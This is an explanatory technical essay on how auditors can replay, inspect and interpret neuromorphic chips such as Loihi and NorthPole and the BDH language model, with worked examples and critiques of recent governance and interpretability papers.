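Davies (2019) described the order of events within a time step in a talk about Intel's chip. All the cores first update their neurons and compare each neuron's charge with its threshold. A neuron above its threshold sends a spike message to every core that holds one of its targets. The receiving core looks up the weights for that sender and adds them to the targets' input for the next step. The chip moves on to the next step only after the cores have exchanged messages confirming that all spikes have arrived.

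Learning on the chip has to follow a local rule. *Online Few-shot Gesture Learning on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2020) gives the general form of the rules that Loihi accepts, which is a sum of products:

$$\Delta W = C_1\,(F_{11} F_{12} \cdots) + C_2\,(F_{21} F_{22} \cdots) + \dots$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in a synapse's weight at one time step, each $C$ is a constant chosen by the programmer, and each $F$ is a local quantity such as a spike or a trace. A trace is a fading record of a neuron's recent spikes. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity needs only two products:

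$$\Delta W = C_{+}\,x\,s_{\text{post}} - C_{-}\,y\,s_{\text{pre}}.$$

The term $s_{\text{pre}}$ is 1 when the sending neuron fires and 0 otherwise, $s_{\text{post}}$ is the same for the receiving neuron, and $x$ and $y$ are the sender's and receiver's traces.

In this example, a trace jumps to 1 at a spike and loses a fifth of its value at every step, and both constants are 2.5. If the sender fires at step 10 and the receiver at step 13, the sender's trace has fallen to $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and the weight grows by 2.5 × 0.512 = 1.28. If the receiver instead fires at step 8 and the sender at step 10, the receiver's trace has fallen to $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and the weight shrinks by 2.5 × 0.64 = 1.6.

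A weight of 60 would thus rise to 61.28, but Loihi stores weights at limited precision, in this example as whole numbers. It rounds up or down at random, and the fraction sets the probability of rounding up, so the new weight has a 28% chance of being 62 and a 72% chance of being 61. Ordinary rounding would discard every change smaller than half a unit, so a synapse that received only small changes would never learn. Random rounding improves learning, but it also makes the result harder for an outsider to check.

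### The chips in use in 2026

Intel's current research chip, Loihi 2, has up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) fitted a model with all 302 of the worm's neurons onto one of these chips. Intel's Hala Point machine combines 1,152 of them and has 1.15 billion neurons. China's Darwin Monkey has more than two billion, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

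Other systems are closer to commercial use. BrainChip's Akida, a fully digital spiking chip for wearables and other small devices, can learn on the device. *Innatera opens Pulsar to sensor developers* (Peddie, 2026) reported in November that Innatera now sells its Pulsar processor to developers through an electronics distributor. Pulsar combines a spiking network with a conventional neural-network accelerator and an ordinary controller, for jobs such as recognising keywords or detecting that somebody is in a room. The same month, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) described a new machine with 656,640 cores at a German supercomputing centre. Its technology, SpiNNaker2, began in neuromorphic research, and its maker is expanding into running AI models.

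IBM has moved away from spikes altogether. Its 2014 TrueNorth chip ran spiking networks that engineers had trained elsewhere. The successor, NorthPole, keeps the neuromorphic principle of placing memory beside the computing elements but performs ordinary neural-network arithmetic. Because "neuromorphic" covers both chips that learn from every input and chips that never change a weight, an auditor cannot tell from the label whether a chip learns while in use.

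### Recording and replaying a run

With learning off, a digital chip is nearly as easy to replay as the 6502. An auditor needs the configuration (the connections, weights, delays and thresholds), the starting state, and a list of the incoming spikes with their time steps. The chip can recompute everything else. All cores wait for one another before each new step, so a slow message should not change the result. *Brian2Loihi* (2021), which describes an emulator for the Loihi chip, reports that the same network configuration gives reproducible results on Loihi, including how it rounds.

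The auditor can also look inside the chip. WikiChip lists read requests and responses among the messages that Loihi's cores exchange, and *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023) describes embedded processors that interact directly with the cores' registers. *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware* (2025) notes that Lava, Intel's software for these chips, can run a network on either Loihi 2 or an ordinary processor, so an auditor without the chip could repeat at least some runs on a conventional computer.

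The input log can become large. Loihi 2's spike port accepts up to 160 million spikes a second, which at eight bytes per spike comes to 4.6 terabytes an hour. A sensor that reports only changes will usually send far less.

When learning is on, the auditor must also save the weights, the traces, and whatever determines the random rounding. At one byte per weight, a snapshot takes 120 megabytes for a full Loihi 2 and 128 gigabytes for Hala Point. Neither size is a serious obstacle. The auditor doesn't need to save every change, because one snapshot and a log of the inputs that followed should be enough for the same chip to repeat its learning.

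An independent check is harder because the *Brian2Loihi* emulator was built without access to Loihi's rounding mechanism. The emulator rounds up and down as often as the chip does, but not always at the same moments. In the earlier example, the chip might store 61 while the emulator stores 62. That difference might later determine whether a neuron reaches its threshold and spikes, which would then affect other weights. An outside auditor can confirm that a learning rule behaves as described, but cannot use the emulator to reconstruct exactly what one chip learned. The manufacturer could remove this obstacle by publishing the rounding mechanism and its starting values.

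A description of the learning rule may not match the rule on the chip. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) presents a network that keeps learning from new samples, updating its weights every 20 time steps. The full rule runs only in simulation, including a version that follows the chip's 8-bit arithmetic, while the chip runs a simplified rule. The paper discloses this difference, but an auditor who examined the simulation would not be examining the rule that runs on the chip.

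On analogue chips, identical inputs may not even produce identical results. Their transistors differ, as those in Mahowald's retina did, and noise and temperature affect their voltages. Suppose a steady input adds 0.4 at each step to a neuron that starts from zero and keeps 90% of its charge between steps. With a threshold of 1, the neuron fires on the third step, when its charge reaches 1.084. If the same neuron on another chip had a threshold of 1.1, it would fire on the fourth step. A sender that fired three steps before the neuron on the first chip would fire four steps before it on the second, so under the timing rule above, its synapse would grow by 1.02 instead of 1.28. Two chips can therefore learn different things from the same data because of physical differences between them.

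An auditor can copy an analogue chip's settings but not its transistors, and can measure its voltages only with limited precision. A practical approach is therefore to run the same test many times on several chips and report the range of results. The auditor can use these results to support a claim such as "fewer than one false alarm in a thousand trials", but not to recover the exact state that produced a particular false alarm.

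Replay leaves open whether a check of one part still holds after assembly. The one-bit adder was easy to test because a carry wire can hold only a 0 or a 1. A spike is also either present or absent, but a neuron responds to when spikes arrive, so one input wire can carry $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, different patterns over 20 time steps. Loihi 2 also allows graded spikes, which carry a number of up to 32 bits, so a single message can take more than four billion values. An auditor can log all these messages but cannot test a core against every possible sequence. If the core is learning, even a thorough test covers only the weights it had at the time.

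### Whether neuromorphic systems escape regulation

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that current AI rules rely on three assumptions that don't hold for neuromorphic systems: that the amount of computation indicates risk, that an auditor can inspect fixed weights, and that training data form a separate, documented set. In their view, a spiking chip does little conventional computation, changes its weights as it runs, and learns from whatever its sensors pick up. They conclude that "neuromorphic systems resist all three modes of auditing", meaning black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access.

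One of their main examples is NorthPole running a language model. IBM's own account, by Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, describes something much more conventional. The model had three billion parameters, and the team trained it beforehand on a trillion tokens of program code in 116 languages. They then reduced most of its numbers to four bits and trained it further to recover the lost accuracy. Software loads the weights onto 16 NorthPole cards at the start, and they stay there. What changes during use is the cache, a working record of the text so far, and an ordinary graphics processor needs one too. (The Dragon Hatchling language model, by contrast, keeps its working state in changing synapses.)

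Nothing in this example prevents weight inspection or dataset documentation. Kashif and colleagues cite IBM's paper to support the claim that such systems rely on continuous learning, but the paper describes an inference appliance that doesn't learn. IBM's newer system, described in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025), has the same design. It combines 288 cards and holds all the weights in on-chip memory during use, and its models are trained offline. An auditor of either system should examine the four-bit model because its weights differ from the original's, but the same precaution applies to compressed models on any hardware.

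NorthPole also shows that physically dividing a model may do little to explain it. In the 16-card system, each of the model's 14 layers has its own card and the output layer has two. A card passes the next one only a list of 4,096 numbers per token, so an auditor could record everything that passes between them. But these numbers are the same kind of internal signal that passes between layers of a dense network on a graphics processor, and putting a layer on its own card does not make them easier to read.

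The claim about compute thresholds also fails for NorthPole. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. That counts the work done in training, whatever chip later runs the model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token, which gives

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{12} = 1.8 \times 10^{22}$$

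operations for IBM's model. This is about 550 times below the threshold, because the model is small. A model above the threshold would still be above it if its owner moved it to NorthPole.

NorthPole's operations are also easy to count. Its 256 cores each perform 4,096 four-bit operations per cycle, or about a million in total. Kashif and colleagues describe the chip as event-driven and estimate that it needs roughly a hundredth of the operations of an Nvidia H100. But both chips run the same model, and Appuswamy and colleagues attribute NorthPole's advantage mainly to the speed of its on-chip memory. The widely quoted claim that NorthPole is 72.7 times more energy efficient is based on an H100 handling one request at a time. Against the most efficient graphics processor setting in IBM's tests, the advantage is 2.2 times.

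A chip that actually trains with spikes supports the argument better, since it performs few floating-point operations. Regulators could count synaptic operations instead. Hala Point can process about 380 trillion synapses a second, so it would need more than 800 years to reach $10^{25}$ synaptic operations. A synaptic operation is not equivalent to a floating-point operation, and a spiking system might one day achieve more with each one. Kashif and colleagues give no example of a spiking system whose capabilities would concern the regulators who set these thresholds.

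The paper's argument is strongest for small devices that learn in the field, such as a health monitor that adapts to its wearer. Two monitors can leave the factory with identical weights and differ a month later, so a certificate for the original version is little evidence of how either one now behaves. The paper overstates the problem by calling these changes inherently hard to record, freeze or reproduce. It cites the original Loihi paper for this, but Loihi is fully digital and gives reproducible results. The description is much more accurate for analogue chips.

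Keeping the training data for auditors makes the privacy problem worse. A log of every input would let an auditor replay what the health monitor learned, but it would also be a continuous recording of the wearer's body. A log from a microphone or camera would include other people too, who may never have agreed to be recorded. Saving periodic snapshots of the weights and deleting the inputs protects privacy better, but then an auditor can see that the weights changed without being able to find out why.

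### Energy per output and the weight-change ratio

Kashif and colleagues want regulators to adopt measures suited to the hardware. They build on NeuroBench, a shared benchmark for neuromorphic systems that specifies common tasks, accepts both spiking and conventional models, and reports accuracy, delay and energy use across different chips. It makes performance claims easier to compare, because developers had previously reported results in units such as joules per inference or spikes per neuron, often on tasks they chose themselves. Kashif and colleagues call it a systems-level audit, but an auditor can't use measurements of speed and energy to determine which parts produced a decision or how the system will behave on an unusual input.

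One proposed measure is the energy needed to produce one output on a standard task. It would reflect efficiency gains that operation counts leave out, but it depends heavily on test conditions. In IBM's figures, an H100 uses about 1.7 joules per token when it handles one request at a time and about 0.2 when it handles 16 together, even though the model and any risk it poses are the same.

The more original proposal is a weight-change ratio. Many neuromorphic chips, according to Kashif and colleagues, can raise a one-bit flag when a learning rule changes a synapse. Counting the flags over a period gives

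$$\text{WTR} = \frac{\Delta W_{\text{flags}}}{W_{\text{total}}},$$

the number of changed synapses divided by the total. If 2,000 synapses out of 1,000,000 have changed, the ratio is 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.002. A regulator could require a device to report this number and restrict any device whose ratio passes a limit. The owner wouldn't have to reveal the weights, and a sudden jump could expose tampering or a faulty sensor.

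The ratio counts changes without measuring their size. If weights run from −127 to 127 and 2,000 synapses change, the ratio is 0.002 whether each weight moves by one unit or across the whole range. Adding up the sizes of the changes would distinguish these cases but would not show which changes matter. In a fall detector, a change to the few synapses that trigger the alarm could disable the device, while 2,000 changes elsewhere might have no effect.

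Small changes can also accumulate while the ratio stays low. If a different 2,000 synapses change in each period, all one million will have changed after 500 periods, but the ratio will have stayed at 0.002. A low, steady ratio therefore doesn't always indicate a mostly frozen model, although Kashif and colleagues suggest it does. Comparing the current weights with those at certification would reveal the accumulated change. To learn whether that change matters, the auditor would have to repeat the original tests of behaviour. The ratio can help the auditor decide when to repeat them.

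### Localised hardware as an aid to interpretation

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, take nearly the opposite view of unconventional hardware. They blame the opacity of deep networks on dense connections, which let many features of the input interact at once. Graphics processors, which move large amounts of data quickly, encourage such networks. They argue that hardware with slow or scarce long-distance communication would force designers to use more localised models, which would be easier to interpret. Each node would need to do more work to make up for the reduced communication.

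They reason explicitly by analogy with simpler kinds of model. One is the generalised additive model, which predicts an output by adding separate functions of each input:

$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n).$$

In an additive model, a reader can plot each function and see what its input contributes. A decision tree tests one input at a time. Both become harder to read when they have to represent interactions between inputs. For instance, no sum of a function of A and a function of B can produce the exclusive-or of A and B. That takes a joint term, as in $A + B - 2AB$, and the number of possible joint terms grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

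The analogy is a good argument for models with few interactions, but a much weaker reason to expect such models from neuromorphic hardware. Locality in an additive model means that inputs contribute separately to the result, while on a chip it means that memory and computation sit close together. NorthPole keeps memory and computation close together but runs a dense language model, and Loihi's message network can carry a spike from any core to any other. A designer could also build an additive model on a graphics processor.

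Seet and colleagues report no experiments. They rate both digital and analogue electronics low on how much each node can express relative to the communication available, and they see little reason for models to be more localised on analogue electronics than on graphics processors. They add that analogue noise makes a system harder to interpret. The options they rate high also have problems: electrochemical, chemical and molecular devices are speculative, and large mechanical computers are far too slow. They argue for research into new hardware, and their paper offers little support for the view that today's neuromorphic chips are easier to audit.

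### Explaining the decisions of spiking networks

Even a frozen, reproducible network still needs an explanation. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) calls spiking networks inherently opaque, like conventional ones, and reports few efforts to explain them. Most familiar explanation methods use gradients, which show how the output would change if an input changed slightly. But in a spiking network, a neuron either spikes or doesn't, so a slight change in its charge usually has no effect on its output but sometimes has a large one.

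*Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021) presents the Spike Activation Map, a method that does not use gradients. It runs an image through the network and highlights, at every time step, the places where neurons have fired in quick succession. To find them, it gives each earlier spike a score that fades with time and adds up the scores for each neuron. If the score halved at every step, a neuron that fired one and two steps ago would score 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, while one that fired four and eight steps ago would score about 0.07. Kim and Panda found that the maps pick out the parts of an image that distinguish its class, even though the method is never given the class label.

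Such a map shows where the network was active, but activity can count against an answer as well as for it. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this with Temporal Spike Attribution, which combines the timing of spikes with the weights they pass through and the network's final probabilities for each class. In a simplified example, suppose two household sensors both fired one step ago, so that each has a timing score of 0.5. If one connects to the answer "breakfast" with a weight of 0.4 and the other with a weight of −0.3, they contribute 0.2 and −0.15, whereas a map based on timing alone would mark them as equally important.

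The comparison used an artificial task and sensor recordings of daily activities at home. In one case, the network classified breakfast as lunch. The attribution map showed that opening a cupboard had counted towards both meals, but more strongly towards lunch, and that the network had a slight bias against breakfast. The activation map could not have separated these influences. One version of the new method also attributes influence to moments when a sensor is silent, which is useful because the absence of a signal can be informative in a spiking system.

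These results come from simple settings, including a network with a single layer. A map can also look sensible without reflecting how the network reached its answer. In the 6502, some transistors appeared to respond to a pixel's brightness although they had no direct role in setting it. A stricter test is to delete the spikes that a map marks as important and check whether this changes the answer more often than deleting the same number of spikes at random. If the chip is still learning, the result applies only to the weights at the time of the test.

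Kashif and colleagues doubt that heat maps will ever suit large neuromorphic systems, because the maps would have to combine spikes from millions of neurons at microsecond intervals. They recommend studying the network's overall dynamics instead: the states it tends to settle into, the rhythms its neurons share and how much disturbance it can absorb. An auditor might be able to detect from these that a network is becoming unstable, but Kashif and colleagues do not demonstrate this on a working chip, and a stable network can still give wrong answers.

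Researchers could test both approaches on spiking circuits whose function they already know. *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware* provides several hand-designed adders for Loihi 2. A sound method should find the neurons that handle the carry. If it can't, there is little reason to trust its results on a trained network.

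## Dragon Hatchling: a language model of locally interacting neurons

Language is a harder test of small-element design than recognising gestures or household activities. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model, BDH, made of neurons that pass signals along weighted connections. BDH keeps its working memory in those connections, which strengthen as it processes a text. The team works at Pathway, an AI company, and presents ease of interpretation as a built-in feature of the design.

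BDH models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters performed about as well on language and translation as GPT-2-style models of the same size. GPT-2 is a 2019 Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. At those sizes, then, choosing BDH for easier audits would mean giving up little performance, but it is still unclear how much easier BDH is to read.

### Beliefs and connections

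BDH can be described as a reasoning system in which each neuron stands for a fact and its activity for the strength of belief in that fact. A connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ then means "if $i$, then $j$". One rule spreads belief along connections, and the other strengthens a connection when activity in $i$ is followed by activity in $j$:

$$A(j) = \sum_i X(i)\,\sigma(i,j), \qquad \Delta\sigma(i,j) = Y(i)\,X(j).$$

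Here $\sigma(i,j)$ is the strength of the connection, and $X$, $Y$ and $A$ are the neurons' activity at different points in the model's cycle. The rule on the left is a graded version of *modus ponens*, the logical step from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". The rule on the right is Hebbian learning, a local rule similar to the spike-timing rule on Loihi.

For example, a model might represent three facts: it rained overnight, the road is wet, and braking takes longer. The only connections run from rain to wet road, with strength 0.5, and from wet road to longer braking, with strength 0.4. If belief that it rained is at its full value of 1.0, belief in a wet road becomes 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, and belief in longer braking becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

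Both connections now grow by the product of the beliefs at their ends. The connection from rain to a wet road rises by 1.0 × 0.5 to 1.0, and the one from a wet road to longer braking rises by 0.5 × 0.2 to 0.5. If rain comes up again, belief in a wet road will be 1.0 instead of 0.5, and belief in longer braking will be 0.5 instead of 0.2.

An auditor who finds a strong connection has found an association that may influence later text, but it is not necessarily a reason. Kosowski and colleagues point out that a connection grows stronger whenever one neuron fires right after another, even if the first did not cause the second to fire. They also say that $\sigma(i,j)$ measures how readily the model will consider the step from $i$ to $j$, not whether that step is true.

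### Fixed weights and changing state

The full model has two sets of connections. Training sets the fixed weights, $G$, which stay the same while the model is in use. The changing strengths, $\sigma$, start at zero and record what the model has processed so far. For each token $t$ and layer $l$, the model computes

$$\begin{aligned}
x_{t,l} &= x_{t,l-1} + \big((G_x^{e}-G_x^{i})\,y_{t,l-1}\big)^{+}\\
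y_{t,l} &= \big((G_y^{e}-G_y^{i})\,\sigma_{t-1,l}\,x_{t,l}\big)^{+}\odot x_{t,l}\\
\sigma_{t,l} &= \big(\sigma_{t-1,l} + (y_{t,l-1}\,x_{t,l}^{T})\odot G_s\big)\,U
\end{aligned}$$

The superscripts $e$ and $i$ mark excitatory and inhibitory connections, the small plus sign means negative values become zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In the first line, signals travel along fixed connections and activate neurons whose excitation exceeds their inhibition. In the second, the model uses its memory of the text, and only neurons that are already active can respond. The third line is the Hebbian rule, in which $G_s$ determines which pairs of neurons have a changeable connection and $U$ adjusts older contributions, for example by letting them fade.

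All the layers use the same fixed weights, although each keeps its own state. An auditor therefore has far fewer weight matrices to study than in a Transformer, where every layer has its own.

The split also makes an examined state easier to reproduce than it is on a chip that learns in the field. An auditor with the weights and the text can reset $\sigma$ to zero and recompute it. BDH has no mechanism for moving what it learns from a text into its permanent weights. Kosowski and colleagues leave that problem to later work, and a version of BDH that solved it could change between audits, as those chips do.

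### Broadcasts in place of wires

Kosowski and colleagues took all their measurements from a restricted version of this model, BDH-GPU, and did not train the full model. They could train BDH-GPU on graphics processors, which made experiments between 100 and 100,000 times cheaper and faster than with designs they could train only on ordinary processors.

In BDH-GPU, each neuron computes a message of, typically, 256 numbers, and the model adds up all the messages and gives every neuron the same total. This replaces sending signals along individual wires, and the researchers compare it to a noisy radio broadcast. They call the interaction local because each neuron still computes only with its own stored numbers and that total. But the total includes messages from all the other neurons, so a neuron does not exchange signals mainly with its neighbours. When the researchers translate BDH-GPU back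 into a graph, every pair of neurons has a changeable connection. They prove that a much sparser graph could do the same work, but they did not build the models they tested that way.

The broadcast also affects what an auditor can read. A model with 32,768 neurons has about 1.07 billion ordered pairs of neurons, so $\sigma$ has that many possible entries in each layer. Instead of $\sigma$, BDH-GPU stores a compressed state, $\rho$, with 256 numbers per neuron, or about 8.4 million per layer. To obtain $\sigma$, the researchers go back through the text and add up the products of neural activity at every token.

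An explanation based on that reconstruction may not match what the system does. The compression packs 32,768 connection strengths at each neuron into 256 numbers, so many different versions of $\sigma$ produce the same $\rho$ and therefore the same behavior in BDH-GPU. The two versions of the model are also equivalent only if we ignore differences in where they rescale their signals, a step that BDH-GPU generally needs in order to train. A reconstructed connection is a reasonable summary of past activity, but an auditor should test its faithfulness separately by altering the corresponding part of $\rho$ and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

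### Groups in the neuron graph

To see whether training produces modules, Kosowski and colleagues trained five models of 24 million parameters from different random starting points. Each had 32,768 neurons, divided by design into four "heads" of 8,192. The researchers multiplied two of the trained weight matrices to get the strength of each neuron's fixed influence on every other, then cut the result into 16 sub-matrices, one for each pair of heads.

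They expected each sub-matrix to contain mostly random noise, caused by squeezing so many connections through 256 numbers, plus a small number of strong positive connections that carry the signal. In every model, 12 of the 16 fitted this pattern. The other four all involved one head that had no such strong connections and seemed to serve inhibition. The researchers left that head out of the analysis because they could not convincingly separate inhibitory signals from noise.

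They then examined one sub-matrix from one model, which they chose as representative. With a strict cut-off, 46,820 of its 67 million possible connections remained, or about 0.07%. These had high Newman modularity, which measures how far connections fall inside groups. The score stayed high even after the researchers lowered the cut-off to admit more than a million connections. By then, the score for comparable random networks had dropped to almost zero. The training had not explicitly pushed the models towards this structure.

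Their theory offers a reason for it. A neuron has to pick out relevant signals from a noisy broadcast, and it can do so if it responds only when enough of its own group is active. Suppose 100 units of an intermediate layer are active, and a neuron has connections to 50 units, 40 of them among the active ones. The strength of the match is

$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{100 \times 50}} \approx 0.57.$$

A neuron with only five active units among its 50 would score 0.07. With 32,768 neurons and 256 numbers per message, the noise is on the order of 0.2, so a threshold can separate the first neuron from the second. Clusters make this kind of filtering work, but the argument doesn't prove that training must produce clusters.

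The comparison with random networks makes it unlikely that the groups arose by chance, but it doesn't show whether a person could name what each group does. The strongest connections also formed a dense core with a looser periphery, which is harder to divide cleanly than a set of separate clusters. Kosowski and colleagues count it as an advantage that neurons can belong to several groups and link them, but this is a drawback for an auditor who wants each part to do one job.

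The same thresholds also create interactions between inputs. The paper describes a case in which either of two inputs alone produces no response, but both together activate every neuron they have in common. An auditor who tried the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. This interaction is easier to find than the exclusive-or, because removing either input when both are on stops the response.

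### The currency synapse

The best-known evidence for readable parts in BDH comes from a model trained on translated proceedings of the European Parliament. Kosowski and colleagues reconstructed $\sigma$ for part of one layer and searched it for connections, which they call synapses, whose strength could distinguish sentences about a concept from other sentences. They found one synapse that strengthened after currency names and another that strengthened after country names. Both worked across languages. The currency synapse strengthened after "British Pound" in English and "livre sterling" in French.

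For a formal test, the researchers had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. They compared the synapse's strength in all 2,500 pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence. The synapse was stronger for the currency sentence in the equivalent of 2,368 pairs (the Mann–Whitney statistic $U$), or 95%. They report a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86, where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The usual formula, $2U/2500 - 1$, gives 0.89, but both figures are high.

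The new sentences were essential because a search this large will turn up some matches by chance. Suppose an auditor searched with ten currency sentences and ten others. A connection that varied at random would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of having its ten highest values on the currency sentences. If 1.07 billion connections all varied independently, about 5,800 would pass by luck. A lucky connection would be very unlikely to do as well as the currency synapse did on 100 new sentences, so that synapse almost certainly detects something real.

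It is less clear what the synapse detects. The test used sentences about parliamentary politics as the contrast, so a synapse that tracked money in general would also pass. Sentences about budgets, wages or bank loans that name no currency would show whether it tracks currencies specifically or money in general. The test also only recorded the synapse's strength. To show that the model uses the synapse, a researcher would have to set it to zero and see whether translations of currency names got worse.

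More importantly, a handful of synapses found through a targeted search provides little evidence about the rest. An auditor wants to know what share of the active connections have a meaning that a person can state and confirm. To estimate that share, researchers would need to sample connections at random, describe each one, and test the descriptions on new text. The search instead started with a concept and looked for a matching connection, so it helps an auditor who already knows what to look for but would not reveal a behaviour that nobody had thought to name.

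Sparse activity at least limits how much an auditor has to read. Only about 5% of the entries in $y$ are typically non-zero, and the share falls when the text is predictable. In one experiment, a model with 65,536 neurons received an eight-letter random word eight times in a row. In its second layer, between 4% and 7.5% of neurons were active while the word was new, and about 2.5% were active once it had begun to repeat. An auditor could use bursts of activity to find when the model stores something.

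### Joining two translators

BDH-GPU grows by adding neurons, so two trained models can be combined into one larger model by placing their neurons side by side. Kosowski and colleagues tried this with translation models, and their experiment directly tests whether a check of one part still holds after the parts are combined.

They first trained a model with 24,576 neurons to translate between English and Spanish. They made two copies and trained one further on English and French and the other on English and Portuguese. Then they joined the two specialists into a model with 49,152 neurons, averaging the few parameters that don't belong to particular neurons, such as those that convert tokens into signals. They tested the result without further training. The figures are prediction losses, for which lower is better:

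| Model | French to English | Portuguese to English | English to French | English to Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish base model | 0.77 | 0.64 | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| French specialist | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 2.54 |
| Portuguese specialist | 0.76 | 0.34 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| Joined model | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Translation into English worsened only slightly, with the loss rising from 0.36 to 0.40 for French and from 0.34 to 0.39 for Portuguese. The loss for translation from English more than doubled, from 0.31 to 0.77 for French and from 0.33 to 0.86 for Portuguese. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token of French fell from 73% to 46%. The joined model also mixed its languages. When the researchers asked for "This is a clear statement" in French, one answer was "C'está uma declaração clare", which is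 partly French and mostly Portuguese.

The broadcast may explain this. Joining the models did not change the weights of each specialist's neurons, but those neurons now received the sum of both halves' messages, an input neither half had been trained on. When the target is English, both halves favour English, and the sum is still usable. When the target is French, the half trained on Portuguese adds its own tendencies. Averaging the shared parameters may also have contributed to the damage. Either way, a thorough test of the French specialist alone would not have revealed the fault, which arose in the interface between the models.

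Kosowski and colleagues report that a small amount of training on all the language pairs restored the model's French, Portuguese and Spanish. This is encouraging for engineers, who could build large models from small ones at low cost. But an auditor could no longer rely on checks made before this training, because it can change any weight in either half of the model. A certificate for the French specialist, for example, would no longer describe that half. The auditor could still use the old tests as a list of what to test again.

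### Predicting large systems from small ones

Kosowski and colleagues want to do more than read individual synapses. They name two situations in which earlier tests no longer cover an AI system: when it works on longer tasks than those tested, and when someone builds it from models that were tested separately. They propose systems so uniform that their behaviour settles into a pattern as they grow. Similarly, a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas in a large tank from experiments on a small one without following any molecule. If a family of models behaved this way, theory could bound the chance of error for a very large model, and small tests could validate long runs.

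The proposal depends on that condition, but the paper presents the limit as a goal and does not prove that BDH has one. BDH also differs from a gas, whose molecules are interchangeable, because each neuron in a typical BDH-GPU model has 768 trained numbers of its own. A law about averages could hold for such a system and still not predict a rare failure that depends on a few particular neurons.

Average performance does seem predictable. The loss of BDH models fell smoothly with size up to 1 billion parameters, and *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski et al., 2026) reports that early experiments with Pathway's newer model show the same kind of scaling from 1 billion to 600 billion. Specific behaviour may be harder to predict, since the joined translator had twice as many neurons as each half and mixed languages in a way that neither half had. This is only a partial counterexample, because the proposed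 limit concerns models trained at each size and nobody had trained the joined model as a whole.

BDH-CQ provides a cleaner test of whether success on short tasks carries over to longer ones. The evaluated version has 150 million parameters and solves visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a rule through a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must apply that rule to a new grid. Engdahl and colleagues made the puzzles gradually harder while keeping the rule the same. When the rule was to extend a line to the edge of the grid, all 48 of the model's answers were correct, at distances of up to eight cells, although the examples showed distances of only one to three cells.

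When the rule was to sort bars by height, the examples contained two to four bars. The model was almost perfect with up to five bars, but solved 29 of 36 puzzles with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. An auditor who had stopped at five bars would have expected sorting to generalize as well as extending lines did. Adding one example with eight bars raised the score on a set of eight-bar puzzles from 0 to 13 out of 24, so the model had failed partly because it had to extrapolate, but it still got almost half of them wrong.

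Combining operations also gave uneven results. The model moved a pattern to a marked position correctly in all 72 cases, and reflected or rotated a pattern correctly in all 72. It rotated and moved a pattern without error, but reflected and moved one correctly in only 47 cases. Swapping two colours worked in 26 cases alone and in none when combined with a move. The reflection is better evidence about combination than the swap, because both of its operations had passed every separate test, while the swap was unreliable alone. These are operations and not physical modules, but a tester who certified them one by one would have made the same mistake as one who certified the translators separately.

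### Outside checks in 2026

BDH-CQ is less readable than BDH in two respects. It works through a puzzle in internal states without writing out intermediate steps in words, and Pathway keeps its dimensions and exact update rules secret. The published equations include one function that updates the memory after each example and another that repeatedly updates a workspace, but they don't define either function. The paper studies the model through its answers and reports no counterpart to the currency synapse.

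Its independent evaluation was a black-box audit, done without access to the weights. Evaluators from Bielik AI and New York University, who also co-wrote the paper, confirmed that the model solves 29.5% of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 benchmark puzzles when it has two attempts at each. According to Pathway, Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the Transformer, also replicated the results. The performance is notable mainly for its low cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. These checks support the claim about performance but cannot support a claim about how the model works inside.

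*Comment on "BDH-CQ"* (2026), a critique posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, rightly argues that the paper falls short of scientific standards because it leaves out core details that outsiders would need to reproduce the system. The comment goes too far in claiming that the failed colour swaps prove the model is fundamentally unable to bind properties to objects, because in another experiment the model learned new colour substitutions from examples and applied them correctly in all 96 cases.

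In BDH-CQ, the weights stay fixed during use and only the temporary state changes. Pathway's *The Post-Transformer era starts here* describes BDH as a model that "rewrites its own reasoning rules" as it runs, which might alarm an auditor who has dealt with chips that learn in the field. When evaluators repeated identical requests, all 419 answers came back identical. Changing the labels and grouping of a second set of puzzles left the total score at 374 of 480, but the full list of candidate answers matched in only 276 cases. To reproduce a particular answer, an auditor should therefore save the entire request, not just the puzzle.

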